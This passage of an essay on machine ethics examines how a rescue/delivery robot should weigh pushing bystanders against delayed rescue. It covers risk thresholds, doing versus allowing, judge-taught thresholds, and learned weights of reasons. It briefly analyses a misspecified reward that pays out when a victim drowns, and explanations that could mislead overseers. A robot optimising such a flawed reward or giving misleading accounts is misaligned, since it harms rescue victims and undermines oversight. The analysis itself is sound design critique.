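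Even when risks are small, the better option can depend on whether choices are evaluated separately or together. Suppose someone twice has to choose between a 4% chance of saving a life and preventing a huge number of headaches, which is worth 4.5% as much as saving a life. Preventing the headaches is better in each choice taken separately. But preventing both sets of headaches is worth less than 5% of a life in total, while the two chances of saving a life are worth 8%. In his thesis, Lee-Stronach acknowledges that the joint proposal works only with a principled account of whether to evaluate single acts or whole sequences.

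This defence suits the priority of rescues over deliveries, since a late package is much like a headache, but it doesn't suit the order δ_C < δ_R well. If sparing people a push could never be worth more than 5% of a rescue, a 6% chance of saving one swimmer would justify pushing any number of people into dangerous water. Someone who thinks a life outweighs any number of headaches has no reason to accept this, because the people pushed off the bridge could die too.

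Lee-Stronach also argues that the impossibility proof affects few real theories, because most can compare an act with its alternatives. Such a theory could forbid any act with a higher expected number of violations than another available act. In the case of the thirty patients, it would select drug A for everyone. Jackson and Smith would object that this is no longer the absolutism of Kant or the Catholic tradition, which they take to forbid certain acts whatever else the agent could do.

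In the bridge case, the comparative rule also needs a way to handle tiny differences in risk. If staying on the shore lowered the risk of a push from 1% to 0.9%, a robot that always had to minimise the expected number of pushes would never step onto the bridge, so it would not deliver packages or reach anyone on the far side.

Huemer's solution is to give up lexical priority. If a violation that is sure to happen is a reason of finite weight W against an act, a violation with probability p is a reason of weight p × W. The reason against one crossing with a 4% chance of a violation then has weight 0.04W, and the reason against twenty has weight 0.8W. If the good done by each crossing outweighs 0.04W, and these benefits also add up, the good done by all twenty outweighs 0.8W. A robot that checks each crossing separately therefore reaches the same verdict as one that evaluates the whole series.

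Threshold deontology can also deal with risk by scaling the threshold to the probability of killing someone. If killing one person is justified only by saving at least 1,000 lives, a 4% risk of killing someone requires saving at least 40, and a risk of one in a thousand requires saving at least one. An ambulance driver may then speed through traffic to save a patient if the risk of killing someone is that low, but may not run over a pedestrian to do so.

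Huemer's proposal is the most workable of these for a robot that acts in small steps, because its verdicts do not depend on how a programmer divides a journey into actions. However, it gives up the fixed ranking, since any reason can be outweighed by enough of another. Someone also has to choose W, which is no easier than choosing a threshold. Huemer doubts that any evidence favours absolutism over a moderate view with very large weights, but an absolutist who finds it offensive to suppose that some benefit, however large, could justify torture will regard that feeling as evidence.

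### Doing harm and allowing it

To settle the bridge dilemma with weights, designers have to decide whether a death the robot causes counts the same as a death it fails to prevent. Someone who ranks the two duties purely by outcome treats them as equal. Under the doctrine of doing and allowing, they are not equal, because doing harm is worse than allowing it.

Philippa Foot described two rescues similar to the bridge case. In the first, a driver hurrying to save five people from the incoming tide has to leave behind another person who needs help. In the second, the driver can reach the five only by running over a person stuck on the narrow road. If the driver goes on, one person dies and five live in both cases. Most people think the driver should go on in the first case and stop in the second, so they are not judging by the number of deaths alone. The robot on the blocked bridge is in the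 second driver's position, except that the person in its way may survive.

James Rachels challenged the doctrine by comparing two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. One drowns the child in the bath. The other comes in to do the same, sees the child slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. The second man seems no better than the first, and Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself. Defenders reply that both men are so wicked that a smaller difference between their acts is hard to notice. Even if the distinction makes no difference in this pair of cases, it could matter in others, and the driver's second rescue suggests that it sometimes does.

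The related doctrine of double effect offers less protection to the person on the bridge. In its absolute form, it forbids intentionally harming an innocent person but can allow harm that one foresees as a side effect of pursuing a good end. Huemer considers it as a solution to the problem of risk, because people might be certain of their own intentions even when they are uncertain about results. He objects that they may also be uncertain whether the person they intend to harm is innocent. On the bridge, however, the push is a side effect, because the fall does not help the rescue and the robot would do better if the bridge were empty. An absolute ban on intended harm would therefore not apply to the push, however likely the person was to drown.

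Dargasz applies the doctrine to her two safety properties, that nobody drowns and that the robot pushes nobody. At one point in the thesis she writes that a drowning would involve causing harm and a push merely allowing it. She must have reversed the two by mistake, since she explains just before that a push can happen only if the robot causes it. A reader who relied on this sentence would think that the doctrine supports ranking the rescue first, when it counts in favour of δ_C.

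Even with the roles corrected, the two properties do not match the distinction exactly. If the robot pushes someone who then drowns, it violates both, and the drowning is harm it has done. If it parks on the bridge and blocks a lifeguard who would have saved the swimmer, the swimmer dies because of the robot, even though it pushed nobody. Many philosophers would count this as doing harm too. A designer who wants the ranking to follow the doctrine would need a rule against obstructing rescues as well as one against pushing.

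The doctrine allows agents to consider outcomes. It makes doing harm harder to justify than allowing it, but it leaves open how much harder, and it does not treat getting someone wet as equivalent to killing them. Suppose that harm done counts ten times as much as harm allowed, that a collision has a 50% chance of knocking the person off, and that one in ten people who fall in will drown. A push then has a 5% chance of killing someone, which counts as much as a 50% chance of letting someone die. The robot should push only if this raises the swimmer's chance of survival by more than 50 percentage points. In a calmer river, where one in a hundred people who fall in will drown, a gain of just over 5 points would be enough.

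## Who sets the threshold, and what the agent can then explain

Someone has to choose the numbers, whether designers use a fulfilment threshold, a reordering rule or weights for harm done and harm allowed. Dargasz argues that programmers should not choose the threshold, τ, because the decision is moral as well as technical. She wants the moral judge, who already teaches the agent its reasons and their ranking, to teach it the threshold too. She leaves open how this would work and who is entitled to be the judge.

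If the judge is a group, its members can compromise more easily on a number than on a ranking. People who disagree about whether δ_C or δ_R ranks higher have only two positions to choose from. But if three members want τ to be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively, and each prefers numbers closer to their own, a majority will prefer 0.5 to any other number. The members still need to know what a τ of 0.5 would make the robot do, and the robot needs a way to learn from their verdicts.

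### Why the current feedback cannot teach a number

In Baum and colleagues' update procedure, a critic who says "you should have done φ because of X" can add a rule and rank it above the rules the agent acted on, but cannot adjust a number.

Suppose τ is slightly too low. The robot waits in front of the bridge, and the judge, who thinks there was too little time for that, objects that it should have rescued the person because they were drowning. The right response would be to raise τ a little. By the published definitions, the effect depends on the design:

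| Design | What the objection changes | What the robot does in the same situation |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilment threshold | Nothing useful | Waits again |
| Reordering rule | δ_p can never bind again | Pushes |
| Fixed ranking with the exception δ_C⁺ | δ_R and δ_C⁺ each outrank the other | Continues its delivery |

With a fulfilment threshold, δ_R already binds the robot, and waiting counts as fulfilling it. Dargasz's program ignores criticism about a duty the agent already recognises and knows how to fulfil. The original algorithm would instead rank δ_R above itself, which a strict order does not allow.

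The second row assumes that the robot stores the new priority as a fact. This fact puts the rescue first and contradicts the conclusion of δ_p, the rule that puts not pushing first when there is time. The judge wanted a slightly higher threshold, but from then on the robot pushes in every conflict, even with minutes to spare, as if there were no threshold.

In the third row, the two rules defeat each other, as they did under the original fixed ranking. δ_R also defeats the ordinary rule against pushing, so no duty remains.

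The feedback is also ambiguous. A bystander who sees the robot standing still may be objecting to its ranking, its threshold, or its estimate of how long the rescue will take. Showing the judge the estimate would help to tell these apart. If the judge accepts the estimate and still objects, the threshold or the ranking is at fault. If the judge thinks the estimate is wrong, the rescue network needs correcting, and changing τ would only hide the error.

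### What a verdict implies about the threshold

A judge can teach the robot a threshold τ without stating a number. Suppose the robot records the expected return of waiting whenever the judge assesses its choice. If the judge accepts a wait that still lets the robot complete the rescue on its fifth step, with a return of 0.66, then τ must be below 0.66. If the judge objects to a wait that delays the rescue to the seventh step, with a return of 0.53, then τ must be at least 0.53.

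If nothing else differs, a judge who accepts a wait at a return of 0.66 and objects to one at 0.53 should also accept one at 0.80 and object to one at 0.40. These two verdicts don't settle what the robot should do if waiting delays the rescue to the sixth step, with a return of 0.59. A programmer who sets τ halfway between the two judged returns, at 0.594, makes the robot push in this case by a margin of 0.003. The programmer has then made a moral choice by picking a convention for filling gaps. It would be better for the robot to treat the case as undecided and ask the judge about it in advance.

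Asking in advance is practical because Dargasz's simulator lets the user place the robot and the people anywhere on the map. The judge can assess invented cases instead of waiting for emergencies, which were rare even in the simulation. If each question tests the midpoint of the remaining range, seven answers narrow the range for τ from 0–1 to a width of less than 0.01.

Real judges will sometimes contradict themselves. If the judge accepts a wait at 0.59 and objects to one at 0.66, no value of τ fits both verdicts. The judge may have made a mistake, or may have considered something that τ leaves out. Perhaps the person on the bridge was frail in the first case and a strong swimmer in the second, so a push would have been much more dangerous in the first. In that case, the robot needs another fact in its premise, and averaging the verdicts would hide the need for it.

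### Learning cut-offs from medical cases

In the 2000s, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built MedEthEx, a program that learned cut-offs from judged cases. It advises health-care workers on whether to accept a patient's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The choice involves three duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm, and to do good. Each action has a whole-number score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the highest degree of satisfaction.

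This type of dilemma has only 18 possible cases on that scale. The Andersons trained the program on four of them, and used the same four with the right and wrong actions swapped as examples of bad choices. They used inductive logic programming, which searches for a general rule that covers all the good examples and none of the bad ones. The program starts with the rule that every action is better than every other, then adds conditions. Each condition sets a threshold, the minimum by which one action must do better than the other on a particular duty, and the program derives these thresholds from verdicts about which action is right.

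According to the principle it learned, the worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm (−1 or worse) or lose a great benefit (−2). The Andersons point out that the lower threshold for harm agrees with Ross's view that harming someone is worse than failing to help them. The principle also gave the accepted answer in the other 14 cases.

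This test is small. The Andersons took the right answers from a published discussion of similar cases and assumed that medical ethicists agree on them. The bridge dilemma has no agreed answer to learn from. Scoring the cases also requires moral judgement. If a patient's decision isn't fully autonomous and no harm is expected, the advice depends on whether someone scores the lost benefit as −1 or −2. On the bridge, the line between a mild and a severe delay would have the same effect as τ, so a designer who scored the cases would still be setting a threshold.

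A related program, EthEl, uses the learned principle to decide when to remind an elderly patient to take a medicine. A doctor enters the greatest harm that could result from missing the dose and the number of hours until it would occur, along with similar figures for the lost benefit. As time passes, the violation of duty grows until EthEl issues a reminder and, if the patient ignores it, contacts an overseer. Expected outcomes therefore affect EthEl's decisions, but anyone who questions a decision can look up the doctor's figures, whereas the bridge robot's figures come from a neural network.

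### Learning the weights of reasons

The Andersons later developed a more general system, GenEth, which still needs consistent cases because inductive logic programming cannot handle contradictions. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) presents a method that can learn from contradictory verdicts. The method gives each reason a numerical weight and adds up the reasons for and against each option. An option is permissible if no other option has a higher total.

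Their model also includes facts that are not themselves reasons but change the weight of one. An amplifier strengthens a reason, an attenuator weakens it, and an undercutter cancels it. In the simplest of their four formulas, a reason that nothing undercuts has the final weight

max(0, default weight + amplifiers − attenuators).

In the bridge example, suppose the reason to hurry has a weight of 4, the reason not to push has a weight of 3, and having time to spare is an attenuator that subtracts 2 from the reason to hurry. The robot pushes in an emergency, because 4 exceeds 3, but waits when it has time to spare, because the reason to hurry falls to 2. The model gives the same verdicts as a reordering rule, though someone still has to define "time to spare".

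Alcaraz and colleagues learn the weights with a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely based on natural selection. The algorithm starts with ten candidate sets of weights and scores each by how many training verdicts it reproduces. It keeps the best sets, combines parts of others, changes some weights at random, and repeats this for 100 generations. The researchers trained the algorithm on 200 cases with five options each and tested the learned weights on 300 new cases.

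With 50 reasons and modifying facts, the learned weights gave the right set of permissible options in at least 90% of new cases on average. With 100, accuracy stayed above 80%. To imitate unreliable judges, Alcaraz and colleagues replaced up to 40% of the training verdicts with random ones. They also tested the model without learning, by giving everything the same weight.

| Formula for final weights | Same weight for everything | Learned weights | Learned from 40% random verdicts |
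|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 62.0% | 90.3% | 90.6% |
| Multiplicative | 69.1% | 92.1% | 92.6% |
| Mixed, first version | 72.6% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Mixed, second version | 72.5% | 94.6% | 94.2% |

Learning the weights added between 22 and 28 percentage points. Alcaraz and colleagues say good weights contribute 30 to 40 points, which is closer to the gap between equal weights and a perfect score. On either figure, much of the accuracy comes from knowing which facts count for or against which options, which experts would have to supply because the algorithm does not learn it.

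The random verdicts did almost no damage, probably because they were not biased towards any particular set of weights. A real judge's errors are less likely to cancel out. If a judge is always too cautious about pushing, the algorithm will learn that caution as if it were correct. A computer also generated the cases from a known set of weights, so the experiments show that the method can recover a weighing of reasons that is hidden from it, but not that it can find a morally sound one. Alcaraz and colleagues say their framework is not ready for real-world use.

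Learned weights also make poor explanations, because different weights can fit the same verdicts. In the bridge example, the reason to hurry could weigh 5 instead of 4, and having time to spare could reduce that weight by 3 instead of 2. The robot would still push in an emergency and wait otherwise. But if rocks below the bridge add a second reason not to push, with a weight of 1.5, the reasons against pushing total 4.5. In an emergency, a robot that gives the reason to hurry a weight of 4 then waits, and a robot that gives it 5 pushes. Neither robot could justify its weight by pointing to the verdicts it learned from, because both learned from the same ones.

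A learned threshold has the same problem on a smaller scale, since a range of values fits the verdicts. But a judge can understand that range and narrow it with one more case. With 50 weights that affect one another, it is much harder to see which case would help. A method that tolerates contradictions may also hide disagreements that would reveal a missing fact. For a delivery robot with a few rules, asking the judge about contradictory verdicts seems better than finding weights that fit most of them.

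### Is a threshold in a rule easier to explain?

Dargasz prefers the reordering rule partly because of what the agent can explain. Suppose a robot with a fulfilment threshold waits in front of the bridge. Based on its reasons, it would explain that it is rescuing someone because they are drowning, and that it is not pushing anyone because someone is on the bridge. But an onlooker would see the robot standing still while a person drowns. Dargasz worries that this explanation, which leaves out τ, would mislead people and undermine their trust.

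With a reordering rule, the explanation is that the robot did not push because someone was on the bridge, and that this reason had priority because waiting kept the expected return of the rescue above τ. Dargasz concludes that the agent's reasons can again fully explain what it does.

But designers can disclose a fulfilment threshold too. Dargasz requires that if a threshold defines what counts as fulfilling an obligation, the agent's explanation must include that definition. The robot could report that standing idle counts as rescuing because its expected return is 0.66 and the threshold is 0.6. A critic would then have the same figures as with a reordering rule and could dispute the same number.

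After disclosure, one difference remains, in the robot's record. If the robot waits and the victim drowns, a fulfilment threshold leaves a record that the robot complied with both duties at every step, whereas a reordering rule leaves a record that it had a reason to go faster and that another reason defeated it. The second is a more honest account to give the victim's family, because the robot delayed the rescue for somebody else's sake.

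A designer could remove much of this difference by also recording which move the strict duty would have required. Renaming the relaxed duty "to keep a good chance of rescue" would also help, because people who read that a robot fulfilled its duty "to rescue" will understand the word in its ordinary sense, even if the manual defines it differently.

The reordering rule is also not fully transparent, because its premise depends on the guarding network's safety limit as well as on τ. Dargasz acknowledges that such a limit is a second ethical hyperparameter. A complete explanation would therefore have to include the safety limit under any of these designs, so the difference between a hidden threshold and a stated one is a matter of degree.

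### The number behind the premise

Even when both thresholds are public, a critic can still ask why the expected return of waiting was 0.66. The reason theory can't explain this figure, because it comes from the rescue network. EthEl's explanation would end with figures that a doctor entered, while the bridge robot's would end with the output of a trained network. The meaning of that output depends on the discount factor, as in the earlier examples, and on how the programmer wrote the reward.

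Dargasz's thesis contains an example of how easily a reward can go wrong. She writes that the agent receives the rescue reward when everyone in the water has been rescued, but her formula gives the reward whenever someone was in the water before a step and nobody is after it. Because the simulation removes drowned people from the map, the formula, taken literally, also rewards the agent when the last person in the water drowns. Her program evidently worked differently, since it counted only 413 rescues in the 1,000 runs with the highest risk of drowning.

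But if a designer trained a rescue network on the printed formula, standing idle would have a return of 0.9², or 0.81, when the victim was going to drown on the third step. With the threshold τ at 0.6, the victim's imminent drowning would make the premise p true, and the robot would wait. An auditor who read the rules, their ranking and the threshold would find nothing wrong.

As an alternative to learning the reward from human feedback, Dargasz considers deriving it from a formula in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about what must happen over time, such as "anyone who falls in eventually gets out". People can read the formula, and the robot may find better strategies than a human would, but the judge may not accept those strategies as fulfilling the duty. She suggests starting with a formula and refining it through feedback. This would make it easier to inspect what the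 estimate is for, but not how accurate it is.

### How far the estimates can be trusted

The published evidence on accuracy concerns the guarding network. In an appendix, Dargasz lists the network's estimates for about fifty states in which one move would take the robot into a person on the bridge. The correct estimate for that move is always 1, and most of the estimates are within about 0.02 of it. Three are much lower, at 0.81, 0.84 and 0.84.

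In all three states, the second person is on the shore at the southern end of the bridge or one field away from it. That person's position doesn't affect whether the robot would push the person on the bridge, but it lowered the estimated risk by up to 0.19. The shield still blocked the move because all three estimates were just above the limit of 0.8. With a limit of 0.85, it would have let the robot walk into someone in all three. A judge asked to choose between 0.8 and 0.85 would have had no moral reason to expect this.

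The guarding network also has the easier task, since it predicts only the result of the next step. The rescue network must predict what happens over many steps, and the appendix has no similar list for it. If the rescue network's errors were as large as 0.19 in either direction, a τ of 0.6 could not reliably sort any rescue with a true return between 0.41 and 0.79. In a river where nobody drowns before the robot arrives, that range includes every rescue due between the fourth and the ninth step.

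Deep Q-learning, which Dargasz used to train the rescue network, tends to overestimate the value of moves. It updates the estimate for a move using the highest estimate among the moves that could follow it, and this favours moves whose estimates are too high. Suppose two following moves are both worth 0.5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The higher estimate is 0.6 in three cases out of four and 0.4 in the fourth, so it averages 0.55. If this makes waiting look better than it is, the robot will wait too often.

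An estimate that is right on average can also be wrong in every individual case. Suppose the victim drowns after 15 steps in the water and has already spent between 0 and 14 there, each equally likely, but the robot cannot see how many. If waiting means completing the rescue on the fifth step, the robot arrives in time in 11 cases out of 15, and the expected return of waiting is about 0.48. The actual return is 0.66 if the robot arrives in time and 0 if it doesn't. With a τ of 0.4, the robot waits in all 15 cases and loses the victim in four. With a τ of 0.6, it pushes in all 15. The simulator has an option that shows the robot the time left, which would help. A more accurate network would not, because the robot would still lack that information.

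If the judge teaches τ through verdicts on cases, the learned value can correct for a constant error in the network's estimates. Suppose the network always overestimates the return of waiting by 0.05, and the judge accepts waiting whenever its true return is above 0.60. The robot will learn a τ of 0.65 and make the choices the judge wants. But its explanation will be misleading, because people who read that waiting requires a return above 0.65 will think the robot is stricter than it is. If the judge instead announces a threshold of 0.60 on principle, the explanation will state the intended standard, but the robot will accept waiting whenever its true return is above 0.55.

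Retraining can also change the effect of τ. When Dargasz moved the dangerous spot, the robot needed a new rescue network, and a new network may make different errors. Even with the same τ, the robot might then wait where it used to push. Designers could guard against this by keeping the judged cases as well as the threshold derived from them. After each retraining, they could rerun those cases and go back to the judge with any where the robot's choice had changed.

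They could also test the estimated value of waiting in a particular state by starting the simulator there a thousand times. In each run, the robot would wait one step and then attempt the rescue, and they would count how many people survive. If the true survival rate is around 70%, the result will usually be within three percentage points of it. The robot could then explain that about 700 of 1,000 simulated victims survived the same delay. A judge can understand this figure without knowing about discount factors, and can dispute it by showing that the real river is more dangerous than the simulated one.
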